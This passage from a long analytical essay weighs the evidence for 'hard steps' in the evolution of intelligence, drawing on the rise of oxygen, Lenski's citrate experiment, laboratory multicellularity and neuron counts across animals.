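In 2026, Brewer and colleagues found that the published formulas disagree less than they seem to. Brewer's original formula gives the probability of life starting this early, taking our existence now as given. In Kipping's, the date of our arrival also counts as evidence. Both follow from the same model, and the early start still doesn't rule out the possibility that life is very rare. But the model gives every inhabited planet the same number of observers, whenever life began there. If planets where life starts late usually run out of time before observers evolve, an early start is less surprising than the model implies.

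Kipping's minimum odds allow for this, but only by assuming that intelligence evolves through a single random process. If several hard steps must follow the origin of life, the odds can be lower. In a comment on Lineweaver and Davis's paper, the physicist Flambaum had argued that life's early start fits a history with about ten crucial steps between the simplest life and humans. In such a history, the chance of life starting could be arbitrarily small.

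The hard-steps model shows how much difference this makes. Let k be the number of hard steps after the origin of life, the last of which has only just happened. If the origin of life was also hard, it and the other k − 1 steps fall like darts on the 4.404 billion years before the present. With more darts, the first is more likely to land early. The odds in favour of an easy origin are then

(k / (k + 1)) × (5.304 / 4.404) ÷ (1 − (1 − t/4.404)^k)

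which equals Kipping's T/(2t) when k is 1.

| Earliest evidence of life | One later hard step | Four later hard steps | Nine later hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils, 3.465 billion years ago | 2.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircons, 4.1 billion years ago | 8.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| LUCA, 4.2 billion years ago | 13 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |

Fixed delays have a similar effect. If Watson's 1.5 billion years of delays could begin only once life existed, the 13 to 1 ratio in the table would fall to about 9 to 1.

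An early date can therefore be evidence that life starts easily, but only moderate evidence, and it is weaker the more time or luck observers need afterwards. If a single improbable event separated the first microbes from humans, LUCA's date is fairly strong evidence that life starts easily. With nine such events, the date should shift the odds by a factor of only about three, even if the date is right.

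## Changing environments as an alternative explanation

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the timing of the major transitions depended on chance. In 2025 Mills and colleagues argued that it may have depended on the state of the planet, in which case there may have been no hard steps. They considered the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They argued that an innovation can be unique without being improbable, and that none of the five could have happened until the Earth could support it. Humans would then have arrived late because the planet took billions of years to become fit for them. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

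### Why an innovation can look unique

Biologists often assume that an innovation was improbable if it appears to have arisen only once, which they call an evolutionary singularity. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler made uniqueness a requirement for any hard step. They saw that a trait might look unique only because other lineages had lost it, so they also required that it depend on many genes, since such a trait rarely disappears without leaving traces in later generations. The second requirement doesn't help if a whole lineage dies out, because no later generations exist to carry the traces.

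The palaeontologist Vermeij argued in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006) that many singularities are illusions of this kind. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations, including the genetic code, sex and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. Vermeij also looked at groups of species that had independently evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% had five or fewer species, and groups that small can easily die out without leaving any evidence. He concluded that most innovations would appear again if history were rerun. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, these include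 photosynthesis and language.

The ages are weaker evidence than they seem. The last half-billion years or so make up only about 12% of Earth's history, so most hard steps would be older than that even if they happened at random dates. Recent innovations may also recur more often because related species can build on the same genes. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, a 2015 review, describes a study in which the same genetic route to an adaptation recurred less often in more distantly related species.

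Mills and colleagues offer a clearer example of how evidence could vanish. Plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from a cyanobacterium that a eukaryotic cell took in more than a billion years ago. Many biologists thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* contains photosynthetic bodies that descend from a different cyanobacterium, which its ancestors took in only 90 to 140 million years ago. Genes in the amoeba's nucleus supply some of these bodies' proteins, as is typical of organelles, the specialised parts of a cell. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that plastids had evolved twice.

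A newer case is the nitroplast, which biologists described in 2024. This organelle in a marine alga turns nitrogen from the air into a form the alga can use, and it too began as a free-living cyanobacterium.

These cases show that eukaryotes have turned bacteria into organelles more than once. They are much weaker evidence about how eukaryotes arose, because both hosts were already eukaryotes, and simple cells lack the machinery for engulfing others. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from 2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago could come from extinct lineages that looked like eukaryotes but arose from separate mergers of simple cells. If confirmed, this would be strong evidence against a hard step.

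An innovation can also stay unique because the first species to have it leaves no room for others. Darwin suggested this about the origin of life in a letter, writing that any new living matter would now be "instantly devoured or absorbed". *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models how this could work for phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light. Phototrophy evolved twice, once with chlorophyll and once with retinal, a simpler pigment.

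Burnetti and colleagues calculated how much energy the chlorophyll and retinal systems capture per unit of protein at different light levels. Chlorophyll does better in dim light because it gets more energy from each photon. Retinal does better in bright light because its machinery is much smaller. The two are equal at about 5% of the brightest light in the model. At every light level, a new system would start out less efficient than one of these two, so it would lose even if it were easy to evolve. Burnetti and colleagues think retinal came first and chlorophyll could still get started because it can power the production of organic matter from carbon dioxide, which retinal cannot.

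The model explains why there is no third system, but it doesn't show that a third would have been easy to evolve. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that first arrivals may also have blocked later origins of life and of eukaryotes, but they modelled only phototrophy. Blocking doesn't always work, since *Paulinella* became photosynthetic in a world already full of algae.

Finally, an innovation can destroy the conditions that produced it, which the astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably needed an oxygen-free environment to begin, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air. But oxygen began to build up only about 2.4 billion years ago, at least a billion years after life began, so something else must have prevented a second origin of life before then or removed the evidence of it. Humans might also have driven related species with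 similar abilities to extinction, but that would not settle how unusual human intelligence is.

We can estimate how much these possibilities weaken the evidence from uniqueness. If a step is hard, it will almost certainly have happened only once on a planet with observers. Suppose instead that it is easy and happened ten times, the number of times life could have begun according to one estimate cited by Mills and colleagues. If each of the other nine lineages had a 10% chance of leaving evidence we would recognise, the chance that none did is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so uniqueness favours a hard step by a factor of only 2.6. If each had a 50% chance, the factor is about 500.

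The factor can fall to 1 but not below it. Lost lineages and blocking can therefore stop uniqueness from being evidence that a step was hard, but they can't make it evidence that the step was easy. It would also be wrong to multiply the factors for all five candidates, because researchers chose those candidates partly for being unique.

### Waiting for oxygen

If none of the steps was improbable, something else has to explain why humans didn't appear billions of years earlier. Carter found it hard to think of a reason for such a delay. Mills and colleagues reply that people who study the Earth's past can easily think of one, since the planet's surface has changed so much.

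The best-known change is the rise of oxygen. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Most estimates put the level after that at no less than 1 to 10% of today's, though it may have been as low as 0.05 to 1%. It settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

| Candidate | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air had enough | When it evolved |
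|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier | 2.5 to 1.6 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed | 800 to 575 million years ago |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | Reliably since 420 to 400 million years ago | About 300,000 years ago |

On these figures, humans could have breathed the air for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Fires in the open need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level, so an industry based on burning fuel could not have existed much earlier either.

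The oxygen threshold for humans comes from the altitude of the highest permanent settlements. It shows what people adapted to today's air can tolerate, and a different intelligent species might have evolved to manage with less. The limit for fire is harder to avoid, because fire cannot adapt to lower oxygen. Between 1 billion and 420 million years ago, oxygen may also have briefly reached levels that humans could breathe.

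The oxygen threshold for animals is more uncertain. By some estimates, the air had enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, in which case a lack of oxygen doesn't explain the delay. By others, oxygen reached the threshold at about the time animals evolved. Researchers based the threshold mostly on living animals, and the ancestors of animals may have coped with less oxygen by beating their whip-like flagella to bring in more of it. But experiments with yeast suggest that a little oxygen can be worse than none for the growth of multicellular clusters.

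Oxygen can't explain the dates of the first two candidates, because both came before there was much of it. Mills and colleagues mention temperature as a possible limit on photosynthesis. Modern cyanobacteria can't grow above about 70 to 73°C, and some chemical evidence suggests that the early oceans were hotter than 70°C. But in many climate models they were at 0 to 40°C, in which case something else, such as a lack of land and fresh water, may have delayed photosynthesis.

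Oxygen does not fully explain the later dates either. The oldest accepted fossils of eukaryotes are about half a billion years younger than the latest date by which the air had enough oxygen for them. Humans appeared about 400 million years after the air became breathable. Either a long series of easy steps or a hard step could account for these delays.

### Why oxygen took so long

Breathable air took more than 4 billion years to develop, on a planet that will be habitable for about 5.5 billion. The delay could presumably have been 100 million years or 100 billion, so the coincidence Carter noticed remains, but now concerns oxygen instead of evolution. Mills and colleagues point out that the selection effect still applies, since we could not have found ourselves in air without oxygen. That explains why we live after the rise of oxygen, but not why oxygen rose so late in the planet's habitable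 period.

The astrophysicist Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, had suggested a reason why the two timescales might match. Ultraviolet light kills unprotected cells, so life may not be able to spread onto land until the air contains enough ozone, which forms from oxygen. Livio assumed that ultraviolet light produced the first oxygen by splitting water vapour. Stars that live longer emit less ultraviolet light, so oxygen would take longer to build up on their planets. He estimated that

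time until life on land ÷ star's lifetime ≈ 0.4 × (star's lifetime ÷ Sun's lifetime)^1.7

For the Sun this gives 0.4. For a star that lives about 1.7 times as long, it gives 1, meaning the star dies just as its planet becomes ready. Long-lived stars are more common than short-lived ones, so many civilisations would orbit stars not far below this limit. They would find that evolution had taken a large part of their star's life, even if intelligence was not hard to evolve.

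Livio offered this to show that a link was possible, not as a realistic model. He also noted that if planets around similar stars differ enough in their timing, Carter's argument works again. The mechanism now looks doubtful, since Mills and colleagues describe photosynthesis as the only significant source of atmospheric oxygen.

If photosynthesis was responsible, Mills and colleagues think oxygen may have been bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. On one view, oxygen took only about 100,000 years to overwhelm the gases that had been removing it. On another, it took hundreds of millions of years, perhaps because the Earth's interior had to cool first. Some models also produce the later rise to modern levels without a special trigger. If these models are wrong and the rise was unlikely, Mills and colleagues accept that a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with geological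 steps in place of biological ones.

Carter considered oxygen in 2007 and reached the opposite conclusion. He found it difficult to explain such a late rise by astrophysics, and thought a hard step in evolution was a more plausible cause. His candidate was sexual reproduction, which would have let life diversify faster. The new forms of life would have left more carbon buried in the ground, where it could not combine with oxygen. On this view, the rise of oxygen is a result of a hard step rather than an alternative to one.

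### Catastrophes across the galaxy

Other critics rejected Carter's choice of the Sun's lifetime as the relevant limit. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, argued that catastrophes can reset evolution long before a star dies. The "Snowball Earth" episodes, in which ice covered most of Earth, might have killed all life on a similar planet with slightly worse luck. They also cited a calculation that a gamma-ray burst could kill eukaryotes up to 14,000 parsecs (about 45,000 light years) away. A single burst could therefore reset evolution across much of the galaxy at about the same time.

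In their model, bursts become rarer by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 billion years, which makes it a version of the neocatastrophism hypothesis. The frequency would have fallen by a factor of only about 2.5 since the Earth formed, but this could be enough to explain why observers arrive late. For example, if intelligence needs 500 million years without a burst, and bursts came every 100 million years on average when the Earth formed, the chance of a long enough quiet period would have risen from under 1% then to about 13% now. If bursts were much rarer, however, the decline would make little difference. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's objection also applies, since much of the delay on Earth came before complex life existed on land or in shallow water.

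Ćirković and colleagues also thought that Carter had been too quick to dismiss coincidences. Unrelated quantities often happen to be similar. For example, they noted that reading their paper takes about as long as a certain X-ray source takes to vary in brightness. This is a fair warning, but we can't use it to decide how much weight to give a coincidence when there is another explanation for it.

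### Four kinds of step

Hanson replied to an early version of Mills and colleagues' paper in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, where he distinguished four kinds of step that life might have to take:

- **Enabling steps** require some condition to change first, such as the amount of oxygen in the air.
- **Delay steps** take a roughly fixed amount of time.
- **Try-try steps** have a constant chance of happening per unit of time, so life can keep trying. The hard steps in Carter's model are try-try steps with a very long average wait.
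- **Try-once steps** succeed or fail once and for all. A planet's mass is an example, because a planet that forms with the wrong mass never gets another chance.

Hanson accepted that each known transition could have been an enabling or delay step, but he objected that explaining them all this way leaves too much to coincidence. The gaps between the transitions are similar to each other and to the time that life on Earth has left, and the hard-steps model predicts both patterns. He also argued that if there was even one hard try-try step, Carter's model still applies to the part of the window that remains after the enabling and delay steps.

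The time left is better evidence than the even spacing, because it doesn't depend on which steps someone chose to count. Its strength as evidence depends on how much the delay varies between planets. Suppose the delay is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10 million to 100 billion years, and that a planet produces observers soon after the delay ends if it is still habitable. If planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion years, only about 5% of those with observers would have had a delay of more than 4 billion years. If intelligence instead depended on one hard step, 27% of planets with observers would have taken that long to produce them, and 72% would have if it depended on four.

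Our late arrival would then favour hard steps by a factor of about 5 to 14. This is moderate evidence, and it would largely disappear if planets like ours all took roughly 4 billion years to build up oxygen. Nobody knows whether they do. Mills and colleagues say it's unclear whether the Earth developed at a fast, typical or slow pace.

Hanson also thinks that the lack of visible alien civilisations requires some very improbable step. If it wasn't a try-try step in our past, he argued, it would have to be a large try-once step, perhaps one still ahead of us. Mills and colleagues discuss try-once steps in their published version. A planet might have the wrong mass, composition or distance from its star, so that oxygen never builds up however much photosynthesis occurs. This kind of luck doesn't show up in the dates, because it is settled when the planet forms. It also wouldn't affect the evolution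 anchor, because engineers don't have to find a suitable planet before searching for intelligence.

### Whether a delay removes the hard steps

Carter had answered part of the oxygen argument in 2007. According to that argument, if humans could not have evolved until the last billion years, our arrival might not seem late, and hard steps would not be needed to explain it. Carter replied that Earth will also stay habitable for less time than he had first assumed. The delay therefore only shortens the window, with somewhat less than a billion years used and about a billion left, and his estimate returns to the one or two hard steps he had proposed in 1983.

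We can repeat this with the dates that Mills and colleagues give. The air became breathable about 420 million years ago. If 1 billion years are left, we arrived 30% of the way through the human window. If 1.86 billion years are left, a longer estimate that *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) defends against two possible objections, we arrived 18% of the way through. The basic formula then gives the chance of arriving this early:

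| Hard steps since the air became breathable | 1 billion years left | 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 9% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.6% |

If oxygen rose late, one hard step since then fits the dates fairly well, but two or more do not. No hard steps would also fit, if the remaining changes were easy but took a few hundred million years altogether.

This explanation also can't rule out luck before the air became breathable. Suppose the first eukaryote was an extremely improbable event that could have happened at any time in the last 2.2 billion years. Given that it happened, there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance that it happened by 1.7 billion years ago, the age of the oldest accepted eukaryote fossils. If life then had to wait more than a billion years for oxygen, the date of our arrival would tell us very little about how lucky that event had been. Watson's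 combination of two or three hard steps with about 1.5 billion years of delays therefore fits the dates at least as well as having no hard steps.

Later papers have treated the matter as unsettled. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) suggests that the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which uses hard steps to predict when expanding civilisations appear. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the model without hard steps as an alternative, but focuses on two possible bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language. These resemble the two hard steps Carter first proposed, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues described our arrival near the end of the habitable window as only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly.

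### A test with other planets

Mills and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on Earth's history. Telescopes are beginning to measure the gases around rocky planets that orbit other stars. The results should depend on which steps, if any, are hard:

| Hypothesis | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is hard | Few atmospheres with signs of life |
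| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard | Many atmospheres like that of the early Earth, and few with oxygen |
| There are no hard steps | All the stages of Earth's atmosphere, depending on the planet's age, and signs of technology on planets that are old enough |

Carter proposed a similar test in 2007. He wrote that finding photosynthesis on many other planets might decisively refute his own scenarios with five or six hard steps, though it would be compatible with a scenario with two.

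This evidence would largely avoid the selection effect, because a planet doesn't need observers for us to measure its air. But it can't easily be used to test the later steps. A planet with plenty of oxygen might have animals or only microbes, so even if such planets were common, eukaryotes, animals and human-like intelligence could each still be extremely rare.

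## Laboratory evolution experiments

Biologists can test some of the later steps by trying to reproduce similar changes in the laboratory. The selection effect doesn't apply there, because the experimenters exist whether or not the changes occur. They can count the populations that fail as well as those that succeed, which nobody can do for planets like ours.

As with the evidence about bats, a laboratory evolution experiment can only test changes that come after its starting point, because every laboratory organism inherits a genetic code and working cells.

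### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a single strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria double six or seven times, reach about 500 million cells and run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive.

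The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways. All of them came to outcompete their ancestor and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and at least three genes changed in all twelve.

One population, unlike the others, evolved the ability to grow on citrate. The medium contains citrate to keep iron dissolved, at about twelve times the amount of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that *E. coli* was growing on the citrate. The first weak citrate users had appeared just before generation 31,500.

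Lenski's experiment began with twelve identical flasks of *E. coli*, and citrate use evolved in one of them after about 31,500 generations. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that after 30 years it had still evolved in only that flask. Observers who could exist only there would know how long citrate use had taken to evolve, but not that eleven other flasks had started out the same and failed. We are in their position when we look at our own ancestry.

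*Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the experiment has run for more than 70,000 generations. Eleven populations that failed for that long and one that succeeded at 31,500 generations add up to about 800,000 generations, or 330 years at the laboratory's pace. If the chance of success was constant, 330 years is the best estimate of the average wait for a success in one population. With only one success, however, the result is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about 60 to 13,000 years.

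### Replaying the experiment

Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve because it depended on one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or because it became possible only after earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test these explanations. If the cause was one rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to produce citrate users, whereas if earlier mutations were needed, bacteria from later generations should be more likely to do so.

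Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestral strain, which implies with 95% confidence that the chance of evolving the ability to use citrate was below about 1 in 2.8 trillion per cell. He also found none among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from 60 bacteria from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the trait significantly more often, though still very rarely.

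Genome sequencing revealed how the trait arose. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) reported that an accidental duplication put a copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that is active in oxygen. Further mutations then strengthened the trait. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, the duplication and one later mutation are enough for full citrate use in a reconstructed strain, but the trait apparently couldn't evolve through these two steps without earlier changes.

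This is partly because the ancestor would have gained nothing from the first step. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes later work on this. Early in the experiment, the bacteria adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. This seems to have altered their metabolism so that taking in citrate, which had been harmful, became slightly beneficial. Highly beneficial mutations also became rarer as the populations adapted, so weak citrate users faced less competition.

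Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defended extremely long waits by arguing that many unlikely conditions have to be met at once. In this experiment, however, natural selection helped to meet the conditions one at a time, for reasons unrelated to citrate. A change that needs several mutations can therefore be much more likely than the product of their separate probabilities suggests. But selection also favoured growth on glucose in the other eleven populations, and none of them has evolved the ability to use citrate.

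### A faster route to the same trait

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained citrate users much sooner by changing the conditions. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, then starved the bacteria for the rest of the week before moving them to fresh medium. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the earliest after 19 days.

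With citrate at the level Lenski used, the results over nine weeks varied by strain:

| Strain | Flasks that produced citrate users |
|---|---|
| K-12, a common laboratory strain | 15 of 16 |
| B | 4 of 12 |
| REL606, the ancestor of Lenski's populations | 6 of 12 |

Half of the REL606 flasks succeeded in nine weeks, which implies an average wait of about 13 weeks. The estimate from Lenski's experiment, for the same ancestor and much the same trait, was 330 years, more than a thousand times longer. These flasks were five times larger than Lenski's, but that explains little of the difference.

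Van Hofwegen and colleagues explained the gap by the daily transfers. Cells with extra copies of *citT* can use a little citrate, which helps them only once the glucose is gone. In Lenski's routine, fresh glucose arrived a few hours later and faster-growing cells outcompeted them. A week without glucose gave them time to multiply, and some then acquired the rarer mutation that switches the gene on properly. The researchers also pointed to a defect that keeps REL606 from recovering succinate, a nutrient that cells lose as they take in citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* likewise states that strain B needs an extra mutation to recover succinate, while K-12 doesn't.

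The explanation is plausible but is based on little sequencing. The researchers sequenced four mutants, all with K-12 ancestry, and three came from the same original mutant. The REL606 mutants also never progressed beyond weak citrate use, the stage that Lenski's population reached just before generation 31,500.

The sharper dispute was about what the result meant. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of citrate use was "an artifact of the experimental conditions", that no new genetic information had evolved, and that *E. coli* may be less able to evolve than biologists assume. Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016), a biochemist's blog post, pointed out that Van Hofwegen's co-author Minnich was a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. It also quoted a reply from Blount and Lenski,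 who didn't dispute the data. They noted that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks when they started with the right genetic background and grew the cells on citrate plates. But they rejected the claim that no new information had evolved, comparing it to saying that *On the Origin of Species* contained nothing new because its words had appeared in other books. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, described the debate as more about semantics than science.

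How long an innovation takes to evolve depends on the environment, since a change in feeding schedule can cut the wait from centuries to weeks. Whether a path is smooth or broken, in Shulman and Bostrom's terms, therefore also depends partly on the environment. Under weekly feeding, each stage towards citrate use gave the bacteria an advantage, while under daily feeding the early stages didn't. *Evolution of Novelty*, a page on the website of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), adds that Lenski deliberately made the environment as simple as possible, which limited the opportunities for new functions. A planet offers many more environments than a laboratory, so a trait's failure to evolve in one kind of flask is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve.

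### Multicellular yeast and algae

Biologists have also watched multicellularity begin to evolve in the laboratory. In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues published an experiment on brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let ten populations settle in their tubes and kept only the yeast that sank fastest, which favoured clumps. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten. The cells stayed attached after dividing, and the clusters reproduced by shedding smaller clusters. Later work traced the change to the loss of a single gene's function.

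Yeast may have had a head start, because it descends from multicellular fungi. The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a better test, since its ancestors were probably always single-celled. In 2019 Matthew Herron and colleagues reported growing it with a single-celled predator that swallows its prey whole. After about 750 generations, two of five populations had evolved multicellular forms that protected them from the predator. No multicellular forms evolved in the control populations, which had no predator.

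These groups are far simpler than animals, which have many specialised tissues, so neither experiment tests whether the origin of animals was a hard step. The experiments show that the first stage is quick when selection favours larger size. Ratcliff's team created that selection by discarding small cells, and we don't know how often something similar happens in nature.

In 2021 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues also tested whether more oxygen makes larger bodies easier to evolve, as the link between oxygen thresholds and the first animals might suggest. They selected snowflake yeast for size at several oxygen levels. The clusters grew considerably larger with no oxygen or with plenty of it than with a small supply. Oxygen gives yeast more energy but penetrates only the outer layers of a cluster. When it is scarce, smaller clusters get more of it per cell and grow faster, which cancels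 out the advantage of size. Smaller clusters don't have this benefit when there is no oxygen at all.

The group then continued the selection for about 3,000 generations over 600 days and published the results in 2023. Five of the fifteen populations couldn't use oxygen. All five evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than at the start. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, so a cluster held together even when many of its connections broke. The other ten populations used oxygen and grew only about six times larger.

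The results complicate the idea that a little oxygen made the evolution of animals possible, although the ancestors of animals may have coped with low oxygen better than yeast does. They also show how much a single condition can affect what evolves, even under hundreds of days of identical selection for size.

### Putting bacteria inside other cells

The origin of eukaryotes is harder to test because biologists have never observed a comparable merger of two simple cells in the laboratory. But they have tested part of what must happen once a bacterium is inside its host.

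In 2024 Gabriel Giger, Julia Vorholt and colleagues at ETH Zurich injected bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* through a microscopic hollow needle. When they used *E. coli*, the fungus built internal walls that prevented a partnership. They then tried *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, a bacterium that lives inside other strains of the same fungus. It passed into some of the fungus's spores, so the next generation inherited it. At first this was rare and the fungus did poorly. The researchers repeatedly selected spores that contained bacteria, and over successive rounds the harm to the fungus fell sharply and the fungus accumulated mutations. In its new host, the bacterium also made a toxin that the fungus could not make before.

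This is evidence that host and bacterium can adapt to each other quickly once they are together and something favours the partnership. It is much weaker evidence about how they got together, because the bacterium entered the cell through a needle, the fungus was already a eukaryote, and the bacterium had already evolved to live inside a close relative of its new host. The experiment also stopped far short of turning the bacterium into an organelle. If the hard part of the origin of eukaryotes was getting a bacterium into a simple cell and keeping both alive, the experiment did not test that part.

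### How rare an event an experiment can detect

Successful experiments can set a strong upper limit on how hard a trait is to evolve. If a change happens in a flask within a few years, it should happen very quickly on a planet where similar organisms live in similar conditions. We learn much less from failed experiments, because a laboratory is tiny compared with a planet.

Lenski's twelve populations go through about 2 × 10^12 cell divisions a year. In 1998 William Whitman and colleagues estimated that the world's bacteria and similar simple cells produce on the order of 10^30 new cells a year. The table compares these two rates for an innovation that is equally likely to arise in any division.

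| Chance per cell division | Average wait in the twelve populations | Frequency on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | Less than 6 months | 10^18 times a year |
| 1 in 10^14 | About 45 years | 10^16 times a year |
| 1 in 10^20 | About 45 million years | 10^10 times a year |
| 1 in 10^30 | About 5 × 10^17 years | Once a year |
| 1 in 10^41 | About 5 × 10^28 years | Once in 100 billion years |

Only the last row describes a hard step. An innovation in the third row would never appear in the laboratory, but it would evolve easily on a planet. It would happen about once a century even if only one cell in a trillion had the right genes and lived in the right place. An experiment therefore can't distinguish rare changes from hard steps unless researchers can break the change into smaller parts and measure each one. Researchers did this for citrate use by replaying evolution from frozen samples,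 which served much like saved intermediate results in a computer search.

The comparison is less lopsided for animals, which have smaller populations. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 240,000 generations ago, assuming 25 years per generation. With 100,000 individuals in each generation, that makes 24 billion births, about as many as the new cells that grow in Lenski's flasks every four days. But apes take years to grow up, so nobody can breed them for 240,000 generations. Biologists also can't repeat the origin of nervous systems, because they would have to start from an animal without neurons and select for hundreds of thousands of generations or more, without knowing which conditions favoured the first neurons.

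## Complex cognition in octopuses, crows and apes

The lineages of octopuses, crows and elephants have evolved separately from ours for 100 million years or more. Our existence guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that any of them evolved elsewhere. An independent origin in another lineage is therefore evidence that the innovation is easy to evolve, even under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom use this reasoning to argue that evolving intelligence was not extremely difficult after the first nervous systems appeared. Their argument matters most if the hard part of designing AI resembles designing brains.

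### What a second origin is worth

Take an ability that some other lineage evolved after it split from ours. Let μ be the average number of independent origins we should expect outside our own line by now, starting from the same common ancestor on a planet like Earth. The chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−μ)

If μ is 3, the chance is 95%. If μ is one in a million, the chance is also about one in a million. A second origin therefore favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of nearly a million.

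Conclusions from the dates of our ancestors' innovations depend heavily on how far the prior extends towards extreme difficulty, but conclusions from a second origin hardly do. Suppose μ has a log-uniform prior from 10^-1000 to 100, which puts more than 99% of the probability on values below 0.01. After we observe a second origin, only about 0.2% of the probability remains below 0.01, and the figure would be the same if the prior stopped at 10^-10.

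This assumes that the second origin is genuine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an octopus's abilities only look like the ones our ancestors needed, or that both lineages inherited the difficult part from their common ancestor. We would then see an apparent second origin at least 5% of the time even if the ability were extraordinarily hard to evolve, so the factor can't exceed 20, however impressive the octopus's abilities are. The more confidently we can rule out such mistakes, the stronger the evidence from animals can be.

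### Common ancestors and neuron counts

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. Biologists disagree about its nervous system. Some infer that it had a nerve cord and a simple brain, because similar genes pattern the nerve cords of flies, worms and vertebrates. In 2018 José María Martín-Durán, Andreas Hejnol and colleagues compared several little-studied groups of invertebrates and concluded that nerve cords had evolved more than once, from an ancestor with a more diffuse nervous system.

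Our last common ancestor with birds lived 300 to 320 million years ago and was a lizard-like animal with a small brain. Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago and was a mammal that already had a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that mammals use for perception and reasoning. Elephants therefore provide evidence only about changes that came after the neocortex, while octopuses provide evidence about almost everything that came after the first simple nervous systems.

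Neuroscientists once judged animals' brains mainly by size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues instead dissolved brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei, which gave much better estimates of the number of neurons. The table combines estimates from this method with older counts for octopuses and honeybees.

| Animal | Split from our lineage (million years ago) | Neurons in total | Neurons in the cortex or its bird counterpart |
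|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 6 or more | About 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 25 to 30 | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | About 100 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | 300 to 320 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Common octopus | At least 560 | 0.5 billion, most of them in the arms | None |
| Honeybee | At least 560 | Just under 1 million | None |

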